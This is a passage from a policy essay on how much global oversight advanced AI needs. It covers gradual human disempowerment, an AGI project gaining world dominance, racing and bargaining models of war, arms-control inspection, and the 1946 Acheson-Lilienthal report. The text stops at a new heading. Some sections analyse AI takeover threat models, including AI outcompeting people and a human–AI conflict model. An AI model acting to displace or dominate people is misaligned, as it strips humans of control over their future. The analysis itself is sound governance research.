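A society that values something besides growth may also be at very little disadvantage. If it wants happy lives, it can anticipate the race for territory, expand as quickly as its rivals, and use its gains for that purpose once nothing is left to claim. Where settlers can easily defend their territory, slow-growing groups gain less new land but keep what they have. On Earth, where almost all wealth already has an owner, a reliable ban on conquest would give a slow-growing country similar protection. Minimal oversight would therefore weaken the selection argument,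 although a fast-growing group could still buy property that it could not take by force.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence through purchases, hiring decisions and laws alone. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because they cannot run without people. Voting and consumer choice help, but much of the effect comes from this dependence, which is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Even the cruellest regimes in history needed people to run them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

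People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earn money by making things for other people, so companies have to respond to what people want.

AI could undo this in steps. A company that keeps human staff pays more and decides more slowly than a rival that uses AI, so it adopts AI too or loses its customers. Employers must pay minimum wages and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Workers speed up the change when they stop training for jobs they expect machines to take. As wages shrink, households have less to spend and companies have less reason to please them. Strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' work. AI systems also take over decisions about investment and suppliers, so less and less of the economy responds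 to human choices.

Culture depends on people to create and pass on stories, art and ideas. If AI produces most of these and also provides companionship, people have less say in what spreads. The state also needs citizens because it taxes their work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and AI may also give it new ways to shape what they believe.

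Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to protect their economic position through politics, because the economy, politics and culture affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing law and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or a basic income but no longer direct the economy, which may appear to be thriving. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction.

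A ban on war would not stop any of this, because nobody uses force. An authority watching for invasions and bioweapons would see only companies buying software and parliaments passing budgets. Under the definition in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the process would not count as devastation until people began to die in large numbers, since economic output might be rising fast. An advocate of minimal oversight could reply that permanent disempowerment is an irreversible disaster and so belongs at scope 2. But preventing it would require the authority to intervene in hiring, taxation and the media, which scope 4 normally covers.

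The argument describes incentives, and nobody has measured how strong they are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for much of their work, the process would stop partway. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to have a remedy. They write that nobody has a plausible concrete plan, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

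### Whether national governments could manage the drift

Even if gradual disempowerment is a serious danger, it could still be a job for national governments. A parliament can tax AI profits, pay every citizen a share, and require a human to judge criminal cases or approve large investments. Countries could try different rules and copy those that worked, as Hayek and Nozick would recommend.

Kulveit and colleagues think that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually give way to those who do not. This is more convincing for companies than for countries. A company that falls behind loses its customers and closes, but a country that grows slowly can survive unless a stronger one is able to coerce it. Japan industrialised quickly after 1868 largely because it feared the Western powers. Minimal oversight would therefore make national steering easier if a global authority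 reliably prevented conquest, because a country could then keep people in charge of its economy and accept being poorer than its neighbours.

Some pressure would remain, because investors and companies can move to countries with fewer rules. Citizens would also have to secure their position while the state still needs their work, because that is when they have the most leverage. Norway offers some hope, since it draws large revenues from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

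The national answer is hardest to defend in the case of a dictatorship. A ruler whose factories and police run on AI has little reason to keep the population content, and an authority at scope 1 would have no right to object. National management could therefore work well in some countries and leave people in others unprotected.

### Futures that fall short

In *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that even if people survive and stay in control, most of what is at stake could still be lost. He expresses the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, or surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century from extinction or permanent disempowerment. *F*, or flourishing, is how good the future would be on average if humanity avoided that loss, as a share of the best feasible future.

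In an example close to his own view, MacAskill sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, so the product is 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise the product to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.10 to 0.125 would add as much as removing every threat to survival. In general, the ratio of the two gains is *S*(1 − *F*) / [*F*(1 − *S*)]. With *S* at 0.95 and *F* at 0.05, the ratio is 361.

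The argument therefore depends on whether *F* is really so low. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think it is, because only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best one. They think even a "common-sense utopia", a society like today's without its most glaring faults and with plenty of what people now want, might be much closer in value to the present world than to the best feasible future.

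Part of the case for active steering is a model in which the value of a future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. Small shortfalls compound, so a future that scores 80 percent on each of ten factors is worth only about 11 percent of the best possible future. One large mistake, such as mistreating an enormous population of digital minds, could cancel most of the value of a society that did everything else well. If the factors were added instead, a future scoring 80 percent on every factor would be worth 80 percent of the best, and survival would again seem to be most of what a good future requires. Few people have firm views about how these factors combine.

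*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that the model's factors never fall below zero. Some futures could contain so much suffering that they would be worse than no future at all, and the model cannot represent them. MacAskill agrees that such futures matter, but his essays are mostly about improving good futures.

People can also hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. The paper argues that future people probably won't agree on the right moral aims without great effort, though trade between groups with different values might make up for some of the disagreement.

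MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that the problem may be intractable. A problem 36 times as large is not a better use of effort if nobody knows how to make progress on it. He also warns that committing today to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He wants the world to aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

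A successful minimal authority would supply part of this by lowering the risk and keeping some futures open. But someone would still have to decide who may settle space or what rights digital minds have, and MacAskill wants people to prepare for those decisions now. He also lists slowing the explosive growth of AI capabilities as a way to keep options open. *Better Futures* therefore argues for steering how the world makes its largest decisions, but gives much less support to a global body that would choose the outcomes.

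### The first AGI project as a world government

Any form of steering needs someone to do it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that a world government will emerge without anyone voting for it. It focuses on the first project to build AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across intellectual work.

The project must decide whose instructions the AI will follow. If alignment works, the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board final authority, and so control over the AI and whatever it builds. If AGI then quickly improves itself into superintelligence, the project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed, stop rivals from building superintelligence and take control of the resources of space. Whether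 to give power back would be up to the project.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project needs outsiders. Nobody knows any of these. It also depends on who is in charge. A company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Rivals could threaten a single government with war or cut off its supply of parts for making chips. A group of governments would be harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies.

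The note bases several recommendations on this possibility and describes them as weakly held. It argues only that the prospect of a world government makes each of them more attractive.

**Membership.** Forethought argues that governments should lead the project, because corporate governance isn't designed to control political power and a chief executive could become a dictator. Several democracies should run it together, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Forethought prefers this to a global democracy partly because it thinks a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, since the United States would have to give up a lot of power. It also cites a survey in which 64 percent of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

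Each member should have a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. If votes followed population, a country could gain control by increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

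**Time limits.** The first arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, like the one the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat made. People would design a better permanent government after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

Countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack.

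The case for excluding most of humanity relies on measuring representation in orders of magnitude. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much moral diversity a government would contain, but a poor way to estimate its legitimacy, because the last step includes nearly everyone who would otherwise have to obey without a vote.

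The promises raise a harder problem, because once the project could disarm the world, nobody could make it share its gains, respect other countries' borders or hold the renegotiation on time. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. The recommendation to make the project multilateral worsens the problem in one respect, because outsiders cannot hold a coalition to its word if they cannot threaten it. Members could restrain one another while they shared control of the AI, but outsiders would have to rely on them to do so.

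### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Forethought would give the decisions to whichever governments lead in AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down, and both companies promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Writing afterward, Landemore and Tang think this cannot end the race, because companies say that slowing down would let China win, and Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage.

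Some proponents of active steering compare the race to develop transformative technology to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. The hunters lack assurance that the others will stay, and such assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and write the limits they apply.

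The analogy holds only if a shared slowdown is worth more to each side than winning. In Forethought's scenario, the winner could rule the world. A government that believed this, and trusted itself with that power, might prefer to race even if it knew everyone else would stop. Better information about its rivals would then give it no reason to slow down.

A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had described how a global deliberation might work. Since time may be short, she would start with a consultation through chatbots that already reach hundreds of millions of people. Within months, this could produce a draft statement of what people want AI to do and never do. Participants would then test and correct the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations,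 that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

Parts of this have precedents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and in some areas the resulting model was less biased than the standard one. In 2022 Meta ran online deliberations about bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. These trials show that companies can consult large numbers of people across borders, but neither company used the trial it paid for to ask the public whether it should slow down.

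Landemore raises several difficulties herself. Chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, so a summary they wrote could leave out much of the world's moral variety. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many signatories violate daily, the final text would bind governments only through reputation and slow pressure. She suggests that countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies, but other governments would have to impose those penalties.

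The assembly would thus have a very wide scope and hardly any strength. It might be most useful when it does not have to act quickly. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. That would give the public a say in even a minimal authority, since an inspector with one narrow power still needs someone to judge when it has exceeded that power.

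### The risk of lasting tyranny

An authority with both wide scope and great strength might never give up its power. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoting his own chapter on totalitarianism on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admitted that the figure involved guesswork. He also argued that turning to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could lead to a greater danger.

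Caplan's reasoning, which he had sketched on Econlib (2005), concerns succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in the system. While freer countries exist, the regime must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their faith, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would face neither rivals nor outside influences. Caplan thought the great technological danger was anything that made succession easier. An AI that kept enforcing the founders' orders after their deaths would make it easier.

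The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government would have nowhere to go, and that voter ignorance, already a problem in national democracies, would get worse.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours is less worried than Caplan. Its overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by capturing a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. It considers this sequence unlikely. But if Forethought is right, one project could use AI both to gain dominance without fighting and to keep it, which would reduce several unlikely steps to one or two.

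Caplan's argument is also a problem for minimal oversight. Rivals restrain a totalitarian state partly because falling behind them is dangerous, and a minimal authority that guaranteed peace would remove much of that danger. The same protection that lets a democracy keep people in charge of its economy would let a dictatorship close its borders and stop worrying about falling behind. Freer countries would at least still exist under a minimal authority, giving people in the dictatorship an example to follow and perhaps somewhere to flee.

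### Deciding for later generations

Steering can do harm even when it is not tyrannical. Every generation has held some beliefs that later ones found appalling, and a world authority in 1800 might have made slavery part of a permanent settlement. Hanson has argued in several essays on AI that descendants' values always drift from their ancestors', and that much of the fear of AI is a more general fear of a changed future. People of earlier centuries would have disliked much about the present, yet few people now wish their ancestors had been able to prevent it.

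In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 essay series, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related worry, C. S. Lewis's warning that a generation able to shape all its successors would hold power over them, even if it meant well. He also asks whether the usual argument for controlling AI applies to people. If a small difference in values is enough to make a future shaped by AI worthless, then small differences between people might be enough too, and everyone would have a reason to seize control of the future from everyone else. Carlsmith wants people to take tolerance and respect for others' boundaries seriously when they influence what comes after them, rather than give up all such influence.

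Advocates of steering can answer that competition or gradual disempowerment may take the decision away from later generations anyway. An authority that slowed these processes would give later generations more choices.

This defence covers only steering that would leave later generations more to decide, such as slowing AI development, refusing permanent claims to space and putting an end date on every major rule. It doesn't cover choosing which industries AI may serve or which values every AI must hold, because those choices would leave later generations less to decide. Even an end date works only if someone can enforce it against the authority, and neither MacAskill nor Forethought has shown how people could do that once the authority commanded superintelligence.

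## Mathematical models of war, races and agreements

Whether an authority that only kept the peace would be enough depends partly on why states fight. War destroys things both sides want, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on a similar settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could prevent such an agreement.

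### The bargaining model

Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B wins all of it otherwise. War costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers any split that gives it more than *p* − *a* to war, and B prefers any split that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Any split that gives A a share between those two figures is therefore better for both states than fighting.

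In Fearon's example, two sides dispute how to divide $100. If each has an even chance of winning the money and war costs each $20, each expects $30 from fighting. Both are better off with any division that gives each more than $30.

The result depends on three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Their leaders must not enjoy gambling with their countries (Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception). And they must be able to divide the thing in dispute, or make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thought these assumptions fairly undemanding. If they hold, the lack of a world government cannot by itself explain war, because states that are free to fight still need a reason to prefer fighting to a less destructive settlement.

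He found two reasons convincing. One is that governments know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have an incentive to bluff. In 1904 Japan had a much better idea than Russia of how a war between them would go. Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. The other reason is the commitment problem, which matters most when one side is about to become much stronger.

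### A rising power and a declining one

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period takes the prize in both periods, for a total of 2. The rising side would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If the declining side fights at once, it expects 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the rising side could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will not accept less, which leaves the declining side at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining side, which is less than 1.5, so it attacks.

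The attack wastes 0.2 that the two sides could have shared, even though neither has misjudged anything. The rising side expects only 0.3 from the war and would promise half the later prize to avoid it, but by the second period it could take more than half, so the declining side would not believe the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state in his model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. He sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders ran serious risks of war partly because Russian power was growing.

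Fearon mentions two possible solutions. A third party could guarantee the agreement, or the rising state could limit its own strength. The table applies each to the example.

| Arrangement | Declining side gets | Rising side gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War in the first period | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Best peace for the declining side, with no authority | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| An authority guarantees the declining side half the later prize | 1.5 | 0.5 |
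| The rising side's later chance of victory stays at 0.6 | up to 1.5 | at least 0.5 |

The guarantee is minimal oversight because it does not limit how strong the rising side becomes. Keeping that side's chance of victory at or below 0.6 requires managing development. At these values the declining side is indifferent between peace and war, and a slightly larger guarantee or a slightly lower limit makes it prefer peace. Both remedies can produce the same division, so the model gives no reason to favour either.

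An authority must enforce the guarantee in the second period, against a state that would beat its rival nine times out of ten. It must enforce the limit before the rise, while that state is still weak. The guarantee therefore requires a stronger authority, even though it is the narrower mandate.

The limit may not need a global authority. The rising side does better under the limit than in a war, so it has reason to accept it voluntarily, provided its rival can see it complying. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain too, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

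The example also quantifies the objection that a night watchman's ban on war would change what states can win in talks. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising state proposes a division and the other state can accept it or fight. If an authority removed the option of fighting and did nothing else, the rising state could claim the whole later prize, leaving the other state with 1 in total. A government that expected 1.5 from war would want a guaranteed share as well as the ban. Guaranteeing its territory would keep the authority at scope 1, but guaranteeing it half the profits from AI would bring the authority to scope 4.

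The limit depends on who has more power in the later bargaining. The limit of 0.6 applies if the declining side gets the best terms its rival would accept. If the rising side can instead make take-it-or-leave-it demands, as Fearon assumed, the limit has to be 0.4.

### How large a shift causes war

This example meets a general condition from Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining fails if the amount one side can secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by keeping the peace. In the example, that amount grows by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8, while peace saves only 0.2.

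The condition becomes simpler for patient states that expect to bargain indefinitely. If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, a one-time rise of more than *d* / (1 − *d*) in a state's chance of victory leads to war. If war would destroy a fifth, a rise of more than 0.25 is enough. If it would destroy half, the threshold is 1, which no rise can exceed. A rational government facing nuclear ruin should therefore accept almost any loss of power. It might still act if it had a less destructive way to stop its rival, such as sabotaging data centres.

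Powell also covers disputes over things that are sources of power. A country that gives up a mountain pass may find it harder to refuse the next demand. Advanced computer chips could work similarly, because a government that sells them to a rival may strengthen the rival's position in later talks. Bargaining can still succeed if each concession changes the balance only slightly, so states are safer trading such things in small amounts than handing over a decisive quantity at once.

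Much of this work assumes that each state acts as one person would. Powell shows that a ruling faction may start a war that harms its country if winning would help it stay in power, because the faction gets a larger share of a smaller total. An international guarantee to the country as a whole would not remove that motive.

An advantage to striking first can also prevent a peaceful settlement. Fearon compares two states in this position to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. If war costs each side 0.1, no peaceful split is stable once a state's chance of victory is more than 0.2 higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. Minimal oversight fits this case well, because a sheriff who reliably stopped surprise attacks would not have to decide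 anything else. But Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about that advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until July.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems that have goals of their own. He expects sudden jumps in AI capability to cause the same commitment problem, and proposes capping the growth of those capabilities. He limits the argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because a far stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting and so has little reason to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants.

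These models are better at explaining how a war could happen than at predicting which crises will end in one. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Governments are unlikely to know *p* to one decimal place, so nobody could work out a safe speed limit for AI from the example above.

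### Racing to build AI

The bargaining model takes the shift in power as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that could produce such a shift, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

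A large *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much each team minds losing to another. At enmity 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own. At enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They did this for three cases that differ in what the teams know. The table shows the risk of disaster that their formulas give when *µ* is 2.

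| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners will benefit them. Teams that know nothing about their chances all choose the same level of safety. When everyone knows everything, the leader lowers its safety until the team in second place no longer gains by undercutting it, so almost no precautions remain when the race is very close. The order of the last two columns can reverse when enmity is low and skill counts for little, but in this model the risk is never higher when teams know nothing than when they have information.

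Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 1 and *µ* at 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results depend on the winner taking everything and on precautions always slowing a team down. If customers avoided unsafe systems, or if safety research also made AI more useful, teams would have less reason to skimp on precautions. The model also has no regulator and no way for the teams to make a deal.

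Minimal oversight could help by reducing enmity. A government that knew it would keep its territory and independence whoever won would have less to fear from losing, and at enmity 0 no team in the model skimps on safety. But the government might still lose markets and influence if a rival won, and a ban on conquest would not protect those. Comprehensive oversight could set safety levels directly or merge the teams. Under either approach, inspectors who published how close the race was could make it more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can prevent the teams from building enough trust to reach an agreement.

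Some people doubt that governments face a race of this kind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it.

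Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute these payoffs. They argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and that winning may not bring the power to dominate everyone else. If racing alone were worth less than 3, the dilemma would become the stag hunt that advocates of a citizens' assembly describe, and a slowdown might need little enforcement. Fearon thought it far-fetched that a few states would fail to solve a stag hunt, since they could simply talk to each other.

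### Inspection that reveals too much

Any limit on weapons or AI needs some way to check compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors may learn more than they need to. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. Inspection must catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow.

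The amount of inspection needed rises steeply as a technology becomes easier to develop. Suppose a deal brings the inspected state a benefit worth 1, which it loses if inspectors catch it cheating or if it succeeds in building the weapon. A secret programme costs 0.1 per period, and success would be worth 5. If the programme has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a given period, the expected gain from cheating, before subtracting the lost benefit of the deal, is 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and inspectors need to catch about one failed attempt in three to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the gain rises to 0.9 and they need to catch about seven in eight.

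Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspection revealed nothing else of military value, because the inspected state could then allow full access without weakening its security. The result assumes that false alarms are rare, that inspection costs little compared with an arms race, and that the inspected state can always allow enough access for inspectors to detect cheating. The last assumption is less certain for software than for warships.

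Several features of AI make the trade-off severe. Inspection has to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian activity, and it is riskier when other secrets are kept nearby. A data centre can train a model for medicine or for weapons design, and an inspector who learns enough to tell the difference may also learn how to build a better model. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the underlying dilemma that governments want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

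A narrow ban can require more inspection than a broad one. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. The first requires visits to a small number of large plants. The second, narrower ban allows production of the material but might require searches of many military bases, because assembling a weapon is a small job that is easy to disguise.

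They also suggest that the great powers between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles to limit mechanised armies. Violations would have been easy to see, but the ban would have badly harmed the civilian economy. Their model does not include this kind of agreement. For AI, a limit on all large training runs might require inspectors only to track chips, while a ban on particular dangerous capabilities would require them to examine the models. An advocate of minimal oversight may therefore have to choose between more intrusive inspection and a broader rule.

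A neutral inspection agency that reported only whether a state was complying would avoid much of the problem. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret, and a rival's spies might still get inside. Better sensors could also help by letting states check more from a distance.

### Deals meant to last

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that states keep agreements more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because they would lose years of cooperation by cheating. But the same expectation also gives them more reason to hold out for better terms before they sign.

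Suppose an agreement would produce benefits worth 1 a year until a fixed date, and one side can either accept half of them now or hold out for a year and then get 60 percent. If four years remain, accepting brings 2 and holding out brings 1.8. If twenty years remain, accepting brings 10 and holding out brings 11.4, so both sides may hold out for the larger share, in which case neither signs.

A permanent settlement on AI would make every clause matter more, and a comprehensive one would have more clauses to dispute. This favours narrow or temporary agreements. But a guarantee that soon expires does little to reassure a declining state that fears what comes afterwards. The argument also depends on both sides being able to tolerate delay. If each month of talks brought unsafe systems closer, governments might settle sooner, though the side that was ahead would still have a reason to stall.

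### Whether a leading state could promise restraint

If the rising side could make its own promise believable, nobody would need a global authority to guarantee it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could do this. In their scenario, the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival, and a rival is considering an attack to prevent this. The United States would promise not to use the AI in that way. They doubt that AI will give any country so much power, but a rival's fear that it will could be dangerous enough.

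Almost every promise has two problems. Consequences that would deter the United States from breaking its word today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or because power changed the existing ones.

Public promises work by putting a country's reputation at risk. But a state that could dominate the world might no longer need other countries' good opinion, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Spending money merely to prove good intentions would be even less convincing, because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early attack and would spend just as willingly.

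A deposit could be more convincing. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. In the two-period example, the declining side expects nothing from fighting in the second period, so the rising side could take the whole prize. The rising side would give up 0.5 by keeping a promise to leave half, so the deposit would have to be worth more than that. If AI made the later prize ten times larger, the deposit would have to exceed 4, more than four times what the two sides had to divide in the first period. The United States might also use its new power to take the chips back.

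Patell and Guest also discuss steps that need no new technology. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, restrict secrecy around weapons derived from AI, and give Congress more control over the use of force. Such laws would need careful drafting. For example, a 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition.

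The most reassuring step would be to make the feared attack impossible, for example by building AI that lacked the necessary capabilities or reliably refused to help. Rivals would then have to verify that every known system was safe and that no secret ones existed. A system that could not design weapons directly might still make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Making those limits permanent could also prevent people from correcting an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong.

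Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, which they consider more realistic. The two-period example supports them. Suppose the rising side's chance of victory might jump to 0.9 or stay at 0.2. If the declining side puts the probability of the jump at four in seven (about 57 percent) or less, peace can be worth at least as much to it as war. An uncertain rival therefore does not need complete proof of good intentions, and several weak assurances together might be enough. But each advance that makes a decisive lead look more likely also increases the reassurance the leader has to provide.

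## Case studies of arms control

In 1946 the United States was close to the position that Patell and Guest imagine for AI. It alone had a weapon that could threaten every rival's survival, and its main rival was working to catch up. It offered to hand the dangerous part of the technology to an international authority. After the offer failed, governments built narrower arrangements one at a time.

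### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, headed a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. In March they delivered the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by studying something close to minimal oversight, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. The group unanimously rejected this because uranium goes through most of the same steps whether it is meant for a power station or a bomb. Guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing a gas through barriers, would take an estimated 300 inspectors.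 Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of scientists and perhaps even students.

The consultants doubted that able people would accept work as dreary as inspection. They also thought an agency that did no research of its own would fall behind, since inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. Above all, they thought governments would fear one another as long as each ran plants that could make explosives, and that this fear would give them a reason to cheat.

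The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority should own and run the dangerous parts of atomic energy development. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and carry out research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could produce isotopes for medicine, operate small research reactors and eventually build power stations, using material leased from the Authority.

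Banning governments from mining uranium would make cheating easier to recognise, because inspectors would not need to work out why a government was mining it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that it is far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to find misuse of a lawful one.

The plan aimed to prevent atomic war, which falls under scope 2, but its methods reached scope 4 for one industry. The Authority would have decided which mines to open, how to compensate their owners, and where to put high-power reactors. The consultants tried to keep the Authority small and left most research to individual countries. They also wanted its plants spread around the world, so that no country would hold a dangerous share if the arrangement collapsed.

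The consultants wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" its fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not possible in practice. Some of the power stations that the consultants classed as safe would therefore have been dangerous, and the Authority would have had to extend its control as the science improved.

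### Why the Baruch Plan failed

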